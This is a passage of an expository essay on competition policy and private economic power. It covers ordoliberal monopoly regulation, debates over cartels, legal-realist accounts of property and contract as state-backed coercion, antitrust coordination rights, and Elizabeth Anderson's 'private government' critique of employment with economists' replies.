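Carl Goerdeler, a former mayor of Leipzig who later joined the resistance to Hitler, made a related criticism in 1938. Böhm had written that the state "organises" competition, and Goerdeler objected that competition is a natural necessity. Böhm could accept that people will always compete for scarce things, because he claimed that they do so usefully only under suitable rules.

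### As if there were competition

Some monopolies are unavoidable. It would be wasteful, for example, to lay two sets of gas pipes in every street. In *Competition as Task* (1937), Leonhard Miksch, a journalist who became an economist under Eucken's supervision, worked out what the state should do in such cases. He classified markets by the number and size of buyers and sellers and assigned each type a legal regime. The state should protect free competition where competition was complete or could become so. Elsewhere, it should regulate firms with some of the strictness a free market would have applied. By 1949 he was calling this an economic policy "as-if". Eucken likewise wanted the monopoly authority to make unavoidable monopolists behave as if they faced complete competition.

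It is hard to say what this requires, even when the authority knows all the costs. Suppose a gas network costs a million marks a year to maintain, each unit of gas costs another mark to supply, and customers use 100,000 units a year.

| What "as if there were competition" might mean | Price per unit |
|---|---|
| The price equals the cost of one more unit, as in the textbook model | 1 mark |
| The price just covers the single network's total costs | 11 marks |
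| Two rival networks each serve half the customers and cover their costs | 21 marks |

If the company charges 1 mark, it goes bankrupt unless the state pays for the network. A price of 21 marks makes customers pay for a second network that nobody has built. No competitive market would produce the middle price, however sensible it looks, because a single network has no competitors.

Friedrich Hayek, an Austrian economist and a friend of Eucken, raised a more basic difficulty in a 1946 lecture. The model of perfect competition assumes that firms already know the cheapest methods and what customers want, but in real markets they learn these things by competing. An authority that tries to copy the result of competition therefore lacks the knowledge that competition would have produced. The monopolist's records cannot supply it, because they show only the monopolist's actual spending and not the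 savings a rival under competitive pressure would have found.

Miksch recognised some of these limits. In *Leonhard Miksch (1901-1950)*, Goldschmidt and Berndt (2003) point out that he often referred to changing markets and differing products, and they read his approach as offering no permanent model for telling which markets can be competitive. They still think a policy against market power needs some standard of comparison. That seems right, but the standard will be more reliable when a similar competitive market exists nearby than when officials have to imagine one.

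The as-if rule also leaves part of the problem of power unsolved. An authority that looked only at prices would find nothing wrong with the lamp maker's marketplace. To protect her, it would have to ask whether a marketplace with rivals could remove good sellers for no reason without losing business.

### A contract like any other?

In 1949 Eucken clashed with the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises over monopoly and what the state should do about it. They were at a meeting of the Mont Pelerin Society, a group of liberal scholars that Hayek had brought together two years earlier. Vanberg could find only a brief account of the argument, by Wilhelm Röpke, who recalled that Mises claimed to represent the only true liberalism and that Eucken answered him in kind.

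Mises defended the "unhampered market", in which the government prevents force and theft but does not otherwise direct business. His American follower Murray Rothbard drew the consequences for cartels. Producers who agree to sell less are deciding what to do with their own goods, and customers remain free to refuse the price. To say that the cartel violates the consumer's sovereignty is, for Rothbard, to forget that producers are sovereign over themselves too. He thought this true even of a cartel formed only to restrict output. (Mises was less absolute. He granted in *Human Action* (1949) that monopoly prices infringe the supremacy of consumers, but he blamed governments for most of them.)

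Vanberg replies that no market is simply unhampered. Somebody must decide which promises the courts will enforce, what counts as fraud and how far property extends, and the word "voluntary" does not settle these questions. He borrows Hayek's distinction between orders aimed at particular results, such as a fixed price for bread, and general rules that apply to everyone. A ban on cartels can be a general rule, so even a bad ban need not contradict the idea of a market. The American economist James Buchanan similarly called it a "libertarian blunder" to extend the defence of ordinary exchange to agreements in restraint of trade.

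The Saxon case strengthens this reply because the cartel sought the state's help, asking a court to make a member pay for selling pulp to willing buyers. Rothbard's side could answer that the court should have refused to enforce the agreement and done nothing more. Without legal support many cartels would collapse, because each member can profit by secretly undercutting the others. Refusing enforcement is a serious alternative to a ban, but it does little against a cartel that enforces its rules by boycotting members who break them.

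Rothbard also asked how a cartel differs from a partnership or a merger, where people also pool their property and stop competing. This is his most difficult challenge for Böhm. If the four largest pulp makers had merged under ordinary company law, they would have ended competition among themselves more completely than any cartel could. The ordoliberals could reply that a merged firm may at least produce more cheaply, while a cartel often just shares out customers. But that is a claim about effects, so they cannot distinguish mergers from cartels by the constitutional argument alone.

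On balance, Vanberg shows that a society may ban cartels without abandoning freedom of contract. Whether it should ban them depends on how much power they create and on the ban's drawbacks, including the risk of trusting the state to enforce it.

### Consumers, power and Hayek

The school never fully settled what competition is for. Böhm praised competition for taking power away, but he also called consumer interests "the sole directly justifiable economic interests" and compared the consumer to an organist at the keyboard of the economy. This sounds close to the consumer welfare standard. If only consumers' interests matter, it is hard to see why anyone should object to a cartel that lowers prices.

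Ordoliberals answer that consumers' interests justify the rules, but that courts should decide cases by applying the rules. Behrens explains that ordoliberals expect the competitive process as a whole to bring prosperity and do not try to measure the effect of each business practice on it. Nobody knows in advance which products or methods customers will prefer, so the law should keep their choices open. A consumer welfare test, by contrast, requires a court to predict the effect of a particular agreement. The ordoliberal answer is coherent, but it means the law will sometimes forbid agreements that would have benefited consumers.

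Eucken's complete competition caused a second problem. It is an ideal picture of an economy without private power, since no firm can influence any price. But Behrens, following Hayek, observes that such a market has no rivalry, because no firm could gain by doing anything differently. A firm that invents a better product has some power over its price until others catch up. A policy that treated all such power as suspect would punish the success that competition is meant to encourage.

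Mestmäcker's generation largely dropped complete competition as a standard and combined Böhm's theory of legal rules with Hayek's view of competition as a process of discovery. They defined restraints of competition as interference with others' freedom to compete and choose. A firm could become dominant by serving customers better, but not through mergers, and it could not use its position to shut others out. This version of ordoliberalism influenced German and European competition law.

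The change made the theory more realistic but less ambitious. Eucken had regarded economic power itself as the danger, whereas Mestmäcker's generation accepted power that a firm had won fairly and restricted how the firm could use it. But how a firm became dominant makes little difference to a seller who has no alternative to it.

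## The legal realists: property and contract as power granted by the state

Böhm contrasted the state, which can command people, with private law, under which equals bind each other only by consent. The American legal realists, a loose group of lawyers and scholars most active in the 1920s and 1930s, thought this contrast was misleading. They argued that judges often presented policy choices as deductions from legal concepts. Some of them applied this criticism to property and contract, arguing that private economic power is public power exercised by private people. An owner can make others obey, they argued, because the state will use force against anyone who uses his property without his consent.

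The realists directed this argument at the courts. In 1923 the Supreme Court struck down a minimum wage for women in the District of Columbia, ruling that it interfered with freedom of contract. The philosopher Morris Cohen replied in *Property and Sovereignty* (1927) that such decisions transferred part of the state's sovereignty to employers, who could now pay wages too low to live on.

### Rights, privileges and powers

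In 1913, the law professor Wesley Hohfeld had given separate names to several legal relations that lawyers all called "rights." If a landowner has a *claim* that a stranger stay off his land, the stranger has a duty to stay off. A *privilege* is only the absence of a duty. The landowner may walk on his land because nobody has a claim that he stay off. A *power* is the ability to change legal relations, as when the landowner lets the stranger onto his land, ending the stranger's duty to stay off.

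A privilege to do something does not imply a claim that others must let you do it. Hohfeld imagined the owners of a shrimp salad telling someone that he may eat it if he can, but that they do not promise to let him. If one of the owners holds on to the dish, that owner does not violate any right of the person who wants to eat.

Hohfeld found judges confusing claims with privileges in serious cases. In 1889 an English court heard a complaint against a cartel of shipping companies that had used rebates and low rates to drive out a rival. Lord Bowen saw an apparent conflict between the rival's right to protection in its trade and the cartel's right to run its business as it liked. Hohfeld answered that the rival's right was a claim and the cartel's was a privilege, so they could not both cover the same conduct. The rival's freedom to trade did not settle whether the cartel had to leave it alone,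 which was a question of justice and policy.

### One worker and one factory owner

In *Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State* (1923), Robert Hale of Columbia University reviewed a textbook by the economist Thomas Nixon Carver. Carver wanted the government to prevent private compulsion, enforce contracts and regulate monopoly prices, but otherwise to leave industry largely alone. He thought that when the government protected property, it merely stopped people from using force against owners. Hale pointed out that it also stops people from using an owner's things peacefully.

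A worker with no savings has to find a way to eat. No law forbids eating in general, but property law forbids him to eat any particular food without its owner's consent, and the owners want money. To grow his own food, he would need land, which also has owners. To make goods to sell, he would need machines, which he may use only on their owner's terms. A factory owner has a claim that the worker keep away from the factory's machines and a power to release him from that duty. Hale concludes that the law "coerces him into wage-work under penalty of starvation".

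The worker can in turn threaten to withhold his labour. He may stay at home only because the law imposes no duty on him to work, so Hale is not quite right that the law neither creates nor destroys this power. Governments have sometimes imposed such a duty. Until the Supreme Court intervened in 1911, Alabama could in effect punish a labourer for taking an advance on his wages and then quitting. Still, the two threats differ, because the owner needs the state to keep other people away from his machines, whereas the worker mainly needs it to leave him alone and protect him from violence.

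An owner feeds a slave or a horse because a starving one works badly. Hale argues that an employer who pays a free worker more than the bare minimum does so out of generosity, a sense of duty, or fear that the worker will leave. So the wage depends on what the employer would lose if the worker left and what the worker would lose if the employer dismissed him.

Suppose the factory would lose 8 dollars a day without this worker, and his next best job pays 3 dollars. Both sides gain from any wage between 3 and 8 dollars. The table shows how the wage changes with the law if they always split the difference.

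| Legal rule | Worker's income if he refuses | Wage |
|---|---|---|
| Existing law | 3 dollars | 5.50 dollars |
| The state pays 5 dollars a day to anyone without work | 5 dollars | 6.50 dollars |
| Employers may agree not to hire anyone who quits, leaving him odd jobs | 1 dollar | 4.50 dollars |

Real bargains need not split the gains evenly, but the worker's skill and the factory's machines are the same in every row. Hale described income in general as "the price paid for not using one's coercive weapons". Twenty years later, in *Bargaining, Duress, and Economic Liberty*, he still maintained that free contract involved more coercion than most people realised.

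If Hale was right, a law that limits ownership alters a relationship that already involved coercion. A minimum wage restricts the owner and any worker who would accept less, but property law already restricted both. He thought that moving control of a factory to public officials or an elected union would likewise transfer the power to constrain people without adding to it.

Hale treated the wisdom of such a change as a separate question. He accepted that unequal incomes can encourage production, and he spent much of the article on how far taxes could reduce the inequality without discouraging work and saving. He compared taxing income that does not encourage production to a streetcar conductor giving change. Giving one passenger $4.95 and another 5 cents looks unfair until one learns that the first paid with a five-dollar bill and the second with a dime. Similarly, a heavy tax on a large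 income may look unfair only because one has ignored the legal rights that produced the income.

### Owners as rulers

Cohen reached a similar view through history. Roman law separated *dominium*, an individual's rule over things, from *imperium*, a prince's rule over people. Feudal law combined them, and a baron who held land also held a court there. Cohen thought modern property still combines the two, because its essence is the right to exclude. If my neighbour needs something I own, the law gives me a limited but real power to make him do what I want. Cohen concluded that "dominion over things is also *imperium* over our fellow human beings".

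Cohen even thought that owners could levy a kind of tax. When a court rules that a gas company may earn 6 per cent on its investment, it gives the company a share of wealth that other people have yet to produce. Böhm worried that cartels would acquire public powers, but Cohen thought that ordinary ownership on a large scale was enough to confer them.

Cohen did not want to abolish private property. He found some truth in the usual defences of it, such as the need for secure possession and the encouragement of work, but thought none of them justified an absolute right. Some compulsion might be necessary in economic life, as it is in politics, but it needed the same kind of justification. The law already required the owner of a tenement to light the halls, mend the roof and provide fire escapes, so Cohen described him as a public official with duties to his tenants. He compared industry to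 an absolute monarchy, and noted that even a general cannot hire and fire soldiers at will. Elizabeth Anderson has since developed the comparison with monarchy into an account of the employer's authority.

Cohen admitted that he had no complete theory of when the state may take property without compensation. Recognising that ownership is a form of power does not determine how much of that power an owner should have.

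### If every bargain is coercive

Hale used "coercion" for the pressure to accept a starvation wage and also for the pressure to pay five cents for a bag of peanuts. Critics object that so broad a term cannot distinguish wrongs from ordinary dealings. The philosopher Matt Zwolinski takes this objection further in *Are markets coercive?* (2026). He argues that a person's right to keep her kidneys is also a state-enforced right to exclude others, so by Hale's reasoning she coerces a patient when she refuses to donate one. He adds that if legal changes only move coercion around, every society has the same amount of it.

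Friedrich Hayek and the American philosopher Robert Nozick avoided this result by choosing a baseline situation against which to judge whether someone is being coerced. *Hayek's Conception of Freedom* quotes Hayek's rule that a supplier's terms are not coercive unless the service is crucial to the customer's existence or to "the preservation of what I most value". His example of a coercive supplier was the owner of the only spring in an oasis where others had settled expecting water. Most employers would not count as coercive under this rule, though Hayek conceded that the manager of a mining town could become a tyrant.

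In a review of Hayek's *The Constitution of Liberty*, the historian Ronald Hamowy argued that the test was unstable. If a host invited someone to a party on condition that he wash the dishes, this would count as coercion if the guest valued social prestige enough. Hayek replied in *Freedom and Coercion* that his main concern had been a society in which people reduce coercion as far as possible. A libertarian critique published by the Mises Institute would restrict the word "coercion" to physical violence. But the spring's owner relies on physical force, or the threat of it, to keep thirsty people away. To call only the trespasser violent assumes that the owner is entitled to the water.

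Nozick openly used a moral baseline. In one example, an owner who beats his slave every day proposes to skip a beating if the slave performs a task. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with how the owner ought to behave. Nozick counted it as a threat because the slave would prefer the treatment that morality requires. By the same reasoning, an employer who offers a hungry stranger an unpleasant job does not coerce him if the stranger had no right to anything better. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, Nozick believed that people have rights before any legal system exists, and that these rights limit what the law may do.

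Hale had already answered part of this. If coercion means pressure that violates someone's rights, one cannot defend a system of rights by saying that it contains no coercion. Hale imagined a driver who demands a thousand dollars from a pedestrian in return for taking care to stop the car. The driver would only be failing to act, but people call his demand a threat because they already think he has a duty to brake. Nozick can accept the point, since he defends the rights directly. But then the dispute is about rights, and it is hard to see how rights that precede law could fix the length of a patent or decide whether shareholders are liable for a company's debts.

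Zwolinski's objection is more damaging. Hale insisted that calling something coercive did not condemn it, so his followers cannot condemn employers just by calling them coercive. Hale also offered no way to measure coercion, so he could not show that its total stays the same. In the table, payments to people without work cut the worker's exit cost from $2.50 to $1.50 a day. The payments require taxes, but losing a little income may matter much less to a rich taxpayer than depending on one employer matters to a poor worker.

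Zwolinski would judge coercion by how important the lost options are, what alternatives remain and how directly one person controls another. Hale had left some room for such comparisons. He observed that traffic police restrain drivers but can give people more actual power to move about, and thought other restrictions could do the same, depending on the facts.

### A permission is not a command

Another objection is that the law lets the factory owner choose whether to turn the worker away or open the factory to everyone. The philosopher Arthur Ripstein, in *Property and Sovereignty: How to Tell the Difference*, accepts that owners and sovereigns can both tell others what to do, but argues that their authority covers different things. An owner can decide who uses her machines, but she cannot make laws for the town or put people on trial. Ripstein also warns against treating property as stewardship,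 as Cohen comes close to doing when he calls a landlord a public official.

Realists can grant that the refusal is the owner's own act, but it has its effect because the state has placed everyone else under a duty to keep out. Similarly, a king who lets a baron decide whom the royal soldiers should remove from a valley is still responsible for the arrangement, even though he has not ordered any particular removal.

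This does not mean the state is to blame for every refusal. People may reasonably want to decide who enters their homes without explaining themselves to an official. But legislators can change the rules on when an owner may refuse. In 1964 Congress banned American hotels and restaurants from turning customers away because of their race.

The defensible claim is narrower than the slogan about public power in private hands. The state cannot stay out of the relationship between owner and worker, because it must decide which refusals and agreements to enforce. Similarly, the marketplace can shut the lamp maker out because the law protects its control of its computers and upholds its contract terms. Legislators can therefore change those terms without disturbing any natural order of the market, but they still need a reason to think the change would be an improvement.

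### Who may coordinate

Hale has found new readers among the mostly American, left-wing legal scholars of the law and political economy movement and, as Zwolinski notes, among conservative critics of the market such as Sohrab Ahmari. In *Antitrust as Allocator of Coordination Rights* (2020), the legal scholar Sanjukta Paul extends Hale's approach to antitrust. She argues that antitrust law, usually seen as promoting competition, determines who may coordinate economic activity, and that it favours the traditional firm run from the top over unions and cooperation between small producers.

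Suppose 40 independent truckers each charge 100 dollars a load and agree to charge at least 120. American courts condemn this as price-fixing without asking how much of the market the truckers control, and the government can prosecute it as a crime. But if a haulage company bought the trucks and hired the drivers, it could charge 120 dollars a load and also set the drivers' routes, hours and pay. Merger law might block the purchase in a small market but would rarely do so in a large one. Paul, in *The Allocation of Economic Coordination Rights*, calls this a blind spot, because the law permits coordination within a firm that it would condemn between separate people.

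The economist Ronald Coase asked in 1937 why firms exist if prices can coordinate production. According to the LPE Project's *Markets Collective Bargaining All the Way Down*, Paul rejects Coase's framing. She thinks markets, like firms, always need someone to coordinate them actively, and that antitrust, property, contract and corporate law together determine who does it. Hale had similarly denied that a coercion-free market existed before the state intervened.

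The boundary has become harder to justify where a company directs people it does not employ. Uber has set fares for drivers it treats as independent businesses, but drivers who agreed on fares among themselves would risk breaking antitrust law. Paul called this a "price-fixing paradox" in a 2017 article. In *Antitrust and the Reallocation of Economic Coordination Rights*, Paul and Steinbaum add that labour law assumes a traditional integrated firm, although economic control now often runs between firms.

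American law exempts employees' unions from antitrust, but independent workers' position is less certain. Seattle gave ride-hailing drivers a right to bargain collectively in 2015, and in 2018 a federal appeals court allowed an antitrust challenge to the law to proceed. In 2022 another appeals court held that jockeys could use the labour exemption even if they were independent contractors.

A defender of the present rule could answer, as the ordoliberals answered Rothbard, that a merged firm may produce more cheaply than a cartel. That is a good reason to be suspicious of the truckers' agreement, but the law lets the haulage company set its price without proving any savings. Congress has also made exceptions for other groups, including farmers, who since 1922 have been allowed to market their crops together through cooperatives.

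Paul shows that these are choices, but not which groups should have the right to coordinate. Dentists with their own practices are small producers too, and patients would have good reason to object if they fixed their fees together. One possible test is how dependent the sellers are. *Coordination Rights Competition Law and Varieties of Capitalism* uses Paul's idea to compare American and European competition law, and the European Union has such a test. Under guidelines the European Commission adopted in 2022, self-employed people who work alone may bargain collectively if they earn at least half their work income from one customer or work through a digital labour platform.

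## The workplace as private government

Hale explained how property law helps an employer to set the wage. Unlike the buyer in most other bargains, an employer also buys the right to give orders, which the worker has to carry out in person. Elizabeth Anderson (2015), in *Liberty, Equality, and Private Government*, two lectures at Princeton, argues that this authority makes the firm a government, and usually one under which people are unfree. The book version, *Private Government* (2017), adds comments from four critics and her reply, which Stephen Macedo summarises in his *Introduction*.

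### What makes a government private

Anderson says that most Americans work in a communist dictatorship, with the chief executive as dictator. She asks her audience to imagine a government that assigns almost everyone a superior. Orders can change without notice, and nobody can appeal them. Superiors may read people's email, search their bags and punish them for their politics or their choice of partner. The government owns all the equipment and plans production centrally. It cannot imprison anyone, so its main punishment is exile, which stands for dismissal, and most exiles have to move to another government of the same type.

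Anderson means the term "private government" to provoke, but her argument rests on how she defines it. For her, a government exists wherever some people can give others orders and back them with sanctions. It is private if the people who take the orders have no say in how it runs and no standing to demand that it consider their interests. So a club can be private to outsiders and public to its members, and an absolute monarchy is a private government even though it is a state. Private government is domination by someone who gives orders, and it comes in degrees because laws, customs and competitors can restrain it.

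American employment fits the definition because of a legal default called employment at will, which lets either side end the job at any time for any reason the law doesn't forbid. Federal law forbids firing workers for some reasons, such as race or union activity, but leaves the rest to the employer. According to Anderson, only about half of American workers have even partial legal protection for what they say off duty.

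Some of her examples concern working hours. In the book's preface she writes that Walmart forbids staff to exchange casual remarks on duty, calling it "time theft", and that Apple's shop workers wait up to half an hour a day, unpaid, to have their bags searched. Nabisco once threatened to suspend women on its production line for using the toilet. Other examples concern life outside work. In the early twentieth century Ford sent inspectors to workers' homes unannounced, and paid its five dollars a day only to those who kept clean homes, did not drink and took in no boarders. A century later Penn State University threatened staff with a surcharge of 100 dollars a month if they refused to answer a health survey that asked about their marriages, finances and plans for pregnancy.

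These cases show what employers are allowed to do, but not how often they do it. Anderson accepts that market pressure, custom and ordinary decency keep most employers from using their full authority. She still makes the republican objection that workers have their liberties only as long as their employers allow it. She says that a quarter of employees already see their workplace as a dictatorship, and that another 55 per cent are one bad managerial decision away from seeing it that way. The second figure estimates how many people are exposed to such a decision, not how many feel oppressed.

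### An ideal made for small shops

On Anderson's reading, the Levellers and Adam Smith favoured free markets because they expected markets to let most men work for themselves. Where a shop had a master, he usually worked beside his journeymen at the same trade, so he could not easily impose a pace or working conditions that he would not accept himself. In the factory, the owner no longer did the same work, and few workers could hope to own a factory. People continued to praise markets as before, and in 1859 Abraham Lincoln still said that a man who remained a hired labourer all his life had his own nature, folly or bad luck to blame. Anderson compares this to blaming the players left standing in musical chairs.

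The historian Ann Hughes replied to Anderson that markets were already hurting many people long before there were factories. Macedo reports that Anderson accepted this, since her subject was what free-market thinkers had hoped for.

The need for many workers to run large machines does not explain why those workers need a boss. For about fifty years after the Civil War, some New England factories operated with very little management. The owner supplied floor space, machinery and materials to independent contractors, each of whom made one part and sold it to the contractor at the next stage. Each contractor had only one possible buyer and supplier, so they haggled constantly. They hid improvements until the next round of bargaining, wore out the owner's machines, and let half-finished parts pile up.

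Coase argued that firms exist because using the market has costs. A firm saves these costs by replacing many bargains with one, in which the worker agrees to obey an entrepreneur's directions within limits. Coase borrowed the phrase "islands of conscious power" for such firms. Nobody can list in advance everything a worker may need to do, so the contract has to leave the entrepreneur some discretion.

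Anderson accepts this as an explanation of hierarchy. But a manager who needs to move a machinist to another bench does not need control of the machinist's love life or Facebook page. Most workers also do not negotiate the limits that Coase mentioned. In most states, a disclaimer in the staff handbook can cancel any promise the handbook seems to make. She concludes that the law sets the terms, and compares them to coverture, the old rule that put a wife's property and person under her husband's control. If the law had kept coverture as the default but allowed free divorce and prenuptial agreements, a few women would have negotiated better terms, but the rest would still have had good reason to object.

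### The employer and the grocer's customer

Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz denied in 1972 that employers have any special authority, in a passage that Essential Scholars' *Firms Exist to Solve Problems* (2023) quotes. A customer can "fire" her grocer by shopping elsewhere or sue him if the goods are bad, and an employer has only the same two powers over a worker. On this view, telling a typist to type one letter instead of filing another is like asking the grocer for tuna instead of bread. Each order is a small renegotiation that either side may refuse.

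Anderson answers that calling workers free because they can quit is like saying Mussolini was no dictator because Italians could emigrate. Quitting does not remove the boss, and in America a worker who quits usually loses her claim to unemployment insurance. Managers can also punish workers without firing them, by cutting their hours, giving them the dirtiest jobs or humiliating them. The comparison between firing a worker and firing a grocer also undermines the theory behind it, because if firms exist to save the cost of constant bargaining, their orders cannot all be new bargains. Anti-Dismal's *Just for fun theory of firm 9* (2009), a post on an economics blog, adds that if you fire your secretary you keep the office equipment, but if you fire your grocer he keeps his shop.

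The largest difference between the grocer and the worker is how much each can lose. The grocer, like Smith's tradesman, depends on no single customer, but a worker with one job loses all her wages until she finds another. Alchian and Demsetz are right that the employer's power comes from being able to withhold something, and if the worker could get an equally good job the same afternoon, his orders would carry little more weight than a customer's. Much of his power therefore depends on how easily workers can leave, though whether easy exit would also free them from domination is a question for later.

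### What it costs to leave

In *Tanner lecture comment*, his reply to Anderson at Princeton, the economist Tyler Cowen (2015) thinks that most people can leave a job easily enough. He argues that companies have to treat good staff well to attract them, and that large firms tend to pay more than small ones and be more tolerant. He doubts that many employers have monopsony power, meaning enough market power as buyers of labor to pay less than a competitive wage without losing their whole workforce.

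Economists measure this power by e, the percentage by which a firm's workforce grows when it alone raises its wage by 1 per cent. Suppose a firm has 100 workers on 20 dollars an hour, and e is 4. To attract one more worker, it must raise the wage by a quarter of 1 per cent, or 5 cents. But it has to pay the extra 5 cents to the other hundred as well, which comes to 5 dollars, so the new worker really costs about 25 dollars an hour. The firm stops hiring when one more worker would bring in just that much. This gives the general formula:

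wage = marginal revenue product × e/(1+e)

The marginal revenue product is what the last worker hired adds to the firm's revenue. When e, the elasticity of labour supply to the firm, is 4, pay is 20 per cent below that amount. If all workers would leave over a one-cent pay cut, e would be infinite and pay would equal the marginal revenue product.

Estimating e is difficult because well-paid workers differ from badly paid ones in other ways. Bassier, Dube and Naidu (2022) used payroll records from Oregon to compare how soon workers with similar histories left again after moving to better- or worse-paying firms. Lamadon, Mogstad and Setzler (2022) used American tax records from 2001 to 2015 and inferred e from how far earnings rose when a firm's business improved. Yeh, Macaluso and Hershbein (2022) estimated what labour adds to output in American manufacturing plants and compared it with pay.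 Dube and colleagues (2020) used experiments that varied the reward for small tasks on Amazon's online marketplace Mechanical Turk.

| Estimate | e | Pay below product |
|---|---|---|
| Lamadon, Mogstad and Setzler | about 4.6 | 18% |
| Bassier, Dube and Naidu | about 4 | 20% |
| Yeh, Macaluso and Hershbein | about 1.9, implied by the pay gap | 35% |
| Dube and colleagues | about 0.1 | about 90% |

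(The last column applies the simple formula, except for Yeh and colleagues, who measured the gap directly.) The estimates vary widely. Sokolova and Sorensen (2021), who collected 1,320 estimates from 53 studies, found that the results depend heavily on the method, and that researchers tend to leave out implausible negative results, which raises the average. The online marketplace is also unusual because its tasks may last only minutes. Still, Cowen's remark that most economists gave monopsony a secondary role was easier to defend in 2015 than it is now. He cited a study that found little such power at Walmart outside parts of the rural South and centre. In the newer estimates, even ordinary firms with many competitors have this power, because workers differ in how they value a commute, a schedule or friendly colleagues.

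Cowen's second argument does not depend on e. A firm with power over its workers may profit more from offering a relaxed workplace, and cutting wages by more than this costs, than from ordering them about. Since governments tax wages but mostly do not tax pleasant conditions, workers may even get too much freedom and too little pay. The argument is sound in theory, and it means that an estimate of e cannot by itself show how harshly a firm treats its staff. But it does not answer the republican objection, because an employer who grants a freedom when that is profitable can take it back when it is not. Chetan Cetty, in *Understanding the claims about labor markets in debates on ‘Private Government‘*, adds that the argument assumes workers have enough bargaining power to trade pay for freedom, and that many of the economists' replies to Anderson assume full employment.

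The formula is also a poor measure of what one person loses by leaving. Lamadon and colleagues estimate that the average worker would give up about 13 per cent of her earnings to stay with her firm. Workers who are dismissed can lose far more. Davis and von Wachter (2011) found that American men who had held a job for several years before losing it in a mass layoff lost the equivalent of 1.4 years' earnings over the rest of their careers if unemployment was below 6 per cent at the time, and 2.8 years' if it was above 8 per cent. Someone who moves by choice in a good year will lose much less, so these figures are at the high end of the range. Many workers also misjudge what they could earn elsewhere. Jäger and colleagues (2024) compared German workers' expectations with what similar workers earned, and found that the low-paid were too pessimistic.

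Cowen also defends employers' discretion to fire workers. Contracts cannot list every kind of misbehaviour, and an employer who dismisses someone over racist posts may be protecting the rest of the staff. He thinks abuses are few and complains that Anderson never counts them. According to Macedo, she answered that wage theft, harassment and unpredictable schedules are rampant at the bottom of the hierarchy. Cowen is right to ask for a count, although he does not supply one either. The frequency of abuse matters a great deal for how urgent reform is, but less for whether a worker who has not yet been abused is free.

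### What is wrong with having a boss?

The philosopher Niko Kolodny sympathised with Anderson but wanted to know exactly what the complaint was. Macedo reports that Kolodny thought something might be objectionable even if bosses never misused their discretion. Kolodny located the problem in inequality, since workers answer to a boss who does not answer to them, while the citizens of a democracy are all governed and all have an equal chance to hold their governors to account. He doubted that the problem was rule by persons instead of general laws, because persons also make and apply laws.

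Kolodny then gave three reasons to worry less about this at work than in politics. Leaving a job is easier than leaving a country, people consent more to their jobs than to their citizenship, and a democratic state can regulate the firm. The evidence on exit partly supports the first reason. Anderson's coverture example weakens the second, because consenting to the best available option does not justify the range of options. The third works well where the law supervises employers, but less well where a legislature has the power to control them and still lets them dismiss people for almost any reason.

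Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, explains that Kolodny has since proposed replacing the republican ideal with non-subordination, which means having no other individual as master. The two ideals overlap, but they can favour different reforms. Someone with a dozen equally good job offers can leave any particular boss, but in every one of those jobs she takes orders from a person she cannot hold to account. If the wrong is that subordination, making it easier to quit will not fix it. According to Macedo, Anderson replied that firms need hierarchy but people also need some autonomy in important parts of their lives, so workers should have more say even if full workplace democracy is impractical.

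### Supervision by software

Giving orders and checking that they were followed used to take a supervisor's time, which limited how closely a firm could direct anyone. Software greatly reduces the time needed for both. In an OECD survey published in 2025, covering more than 6,000 managers in six countries, 90 per cent of the American managers said their firms used software to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers. The figure averaged 79 per cent across the four European countries and was 40 per cent in Japan. Most managers thought the software improved their decisions, but nearly two thirds had some worry about it, such as not knowing who was accountable for a decision or being unable to follow its logic. When managers cannot follow the logic, workers may find it hard to get reasons for decisions.

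The French data protection authority fined Amazon's warehouse company in December 2023 after examining how it used workers' hand scanners. The system recorded any scanner idle for ten minutes or more, and flagged items scanned less than 1.25 seconds apart as a possible source of error. Schlund and Zitek (2024) tested reactions to such monitoring in four experiments. Participants who believed an algorithm was watching them complained more than those watched by a person, and did worse when the task was to think up ideas. They minded less when the stated purpose was to help them improve. The experiments used short tasks and imagined jobs, so the results may not apply to people who have worked under such systems for years.

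### Exit, limits and voice

Anderson and Cowen agree that leaving should be easier. Cowen would loosen the ties between a particular job and a worker's health insurance or visa. Anderson's main target is the non-compete clause, which bars a worker from joining a rival for some time after she leaves. Starr, Prescott and Bishara (2021) surveyed 11,505 Americans and found that about 18 per cent were bound by one, including many in low-paid jobs. Only a tenth had negotiated over it, and about a third first saw it after accepting the job. Colvin and Shierholz (2019) surveyed employers instead and estimated that the clauses bound between 28 and 47 per cent of private-sector workers. Lipsitz and Starr (2022) found that hourly pay rose by 2 to 3 per cent on average when Oregon banned the clauses for most hourly workers in 2008.

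In April 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission voted to ban nearly all non-competes. A federal court in Texas struck the rule down that August, before it took effect, holding that the Commission had no authority to make it. In September 2025 the Commission, by then under a Republican majority, dropped its appeals and said it would challenge non-competes case by case. California has refused to enforce most non-competes since the nineteenth century, with no obvious harm to its technology firms.

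Limits on employers' authority help workers who cannot leave their jobs. Anderson proposes a workers' bill of rights that would protect workers' political activity, speech and sex lives outside working hours. This would cost firms little, since their efficiency rarely depends on controlling these things. General protection against dismissal is harder to design, and she grants that expensive procedures discourage hiring. Autor, Donohue and Schwab (2006) compared American states as their courts adopted exceptions to employment at will. One exception, which treats an employer's assurances as a contract, reduced employment by roughly 1 per cent, while two others had no clear effect. Low-paid workers can also seldom afford a lawsuit to enforce their rights. The European Union has gone further in restricting management by software. Its directive on platform work, which member states must put into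 national law by December 2026, requires a human to make any decision to suspend or dismiss a platform worker.

Anderson thinks no set of limits on employers can replace a voice for workers, because rules written for every workplace set only a minimum and leave the boss in charge of the rest. Unions are the usual way for American workers to have a voice, but by 2024 fewer than 6 per cent of those in the private sector belonged to one. She is more hopeful about German codetermination. In companies with more than 500 employees, workers elect a third of the supervisory board, which appoints and oversees the managers. In companies with more than 2,000, they elect half, though the shareholders' side can break a tie.

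Cowen objects that worker representation on company boards costs shareholders about 26 per cent of their companies' value. He cites Gorton and Schmid (2002), who compared companies where workers held half the seats with companies where they held a third. The law gives workers half the seats in the biggest firms, so the effect of the seats is hard to separate from that of size. Jäger, Schoefer and Heining (2021) found a cleaner comparison. A reform of August 1994 exempted new stock corporations with fewer than 500 employees from having workers on the board, while those founded just before it had to keep them. Worker representation made no difference to wages, and if anything the firms that had it invested more.

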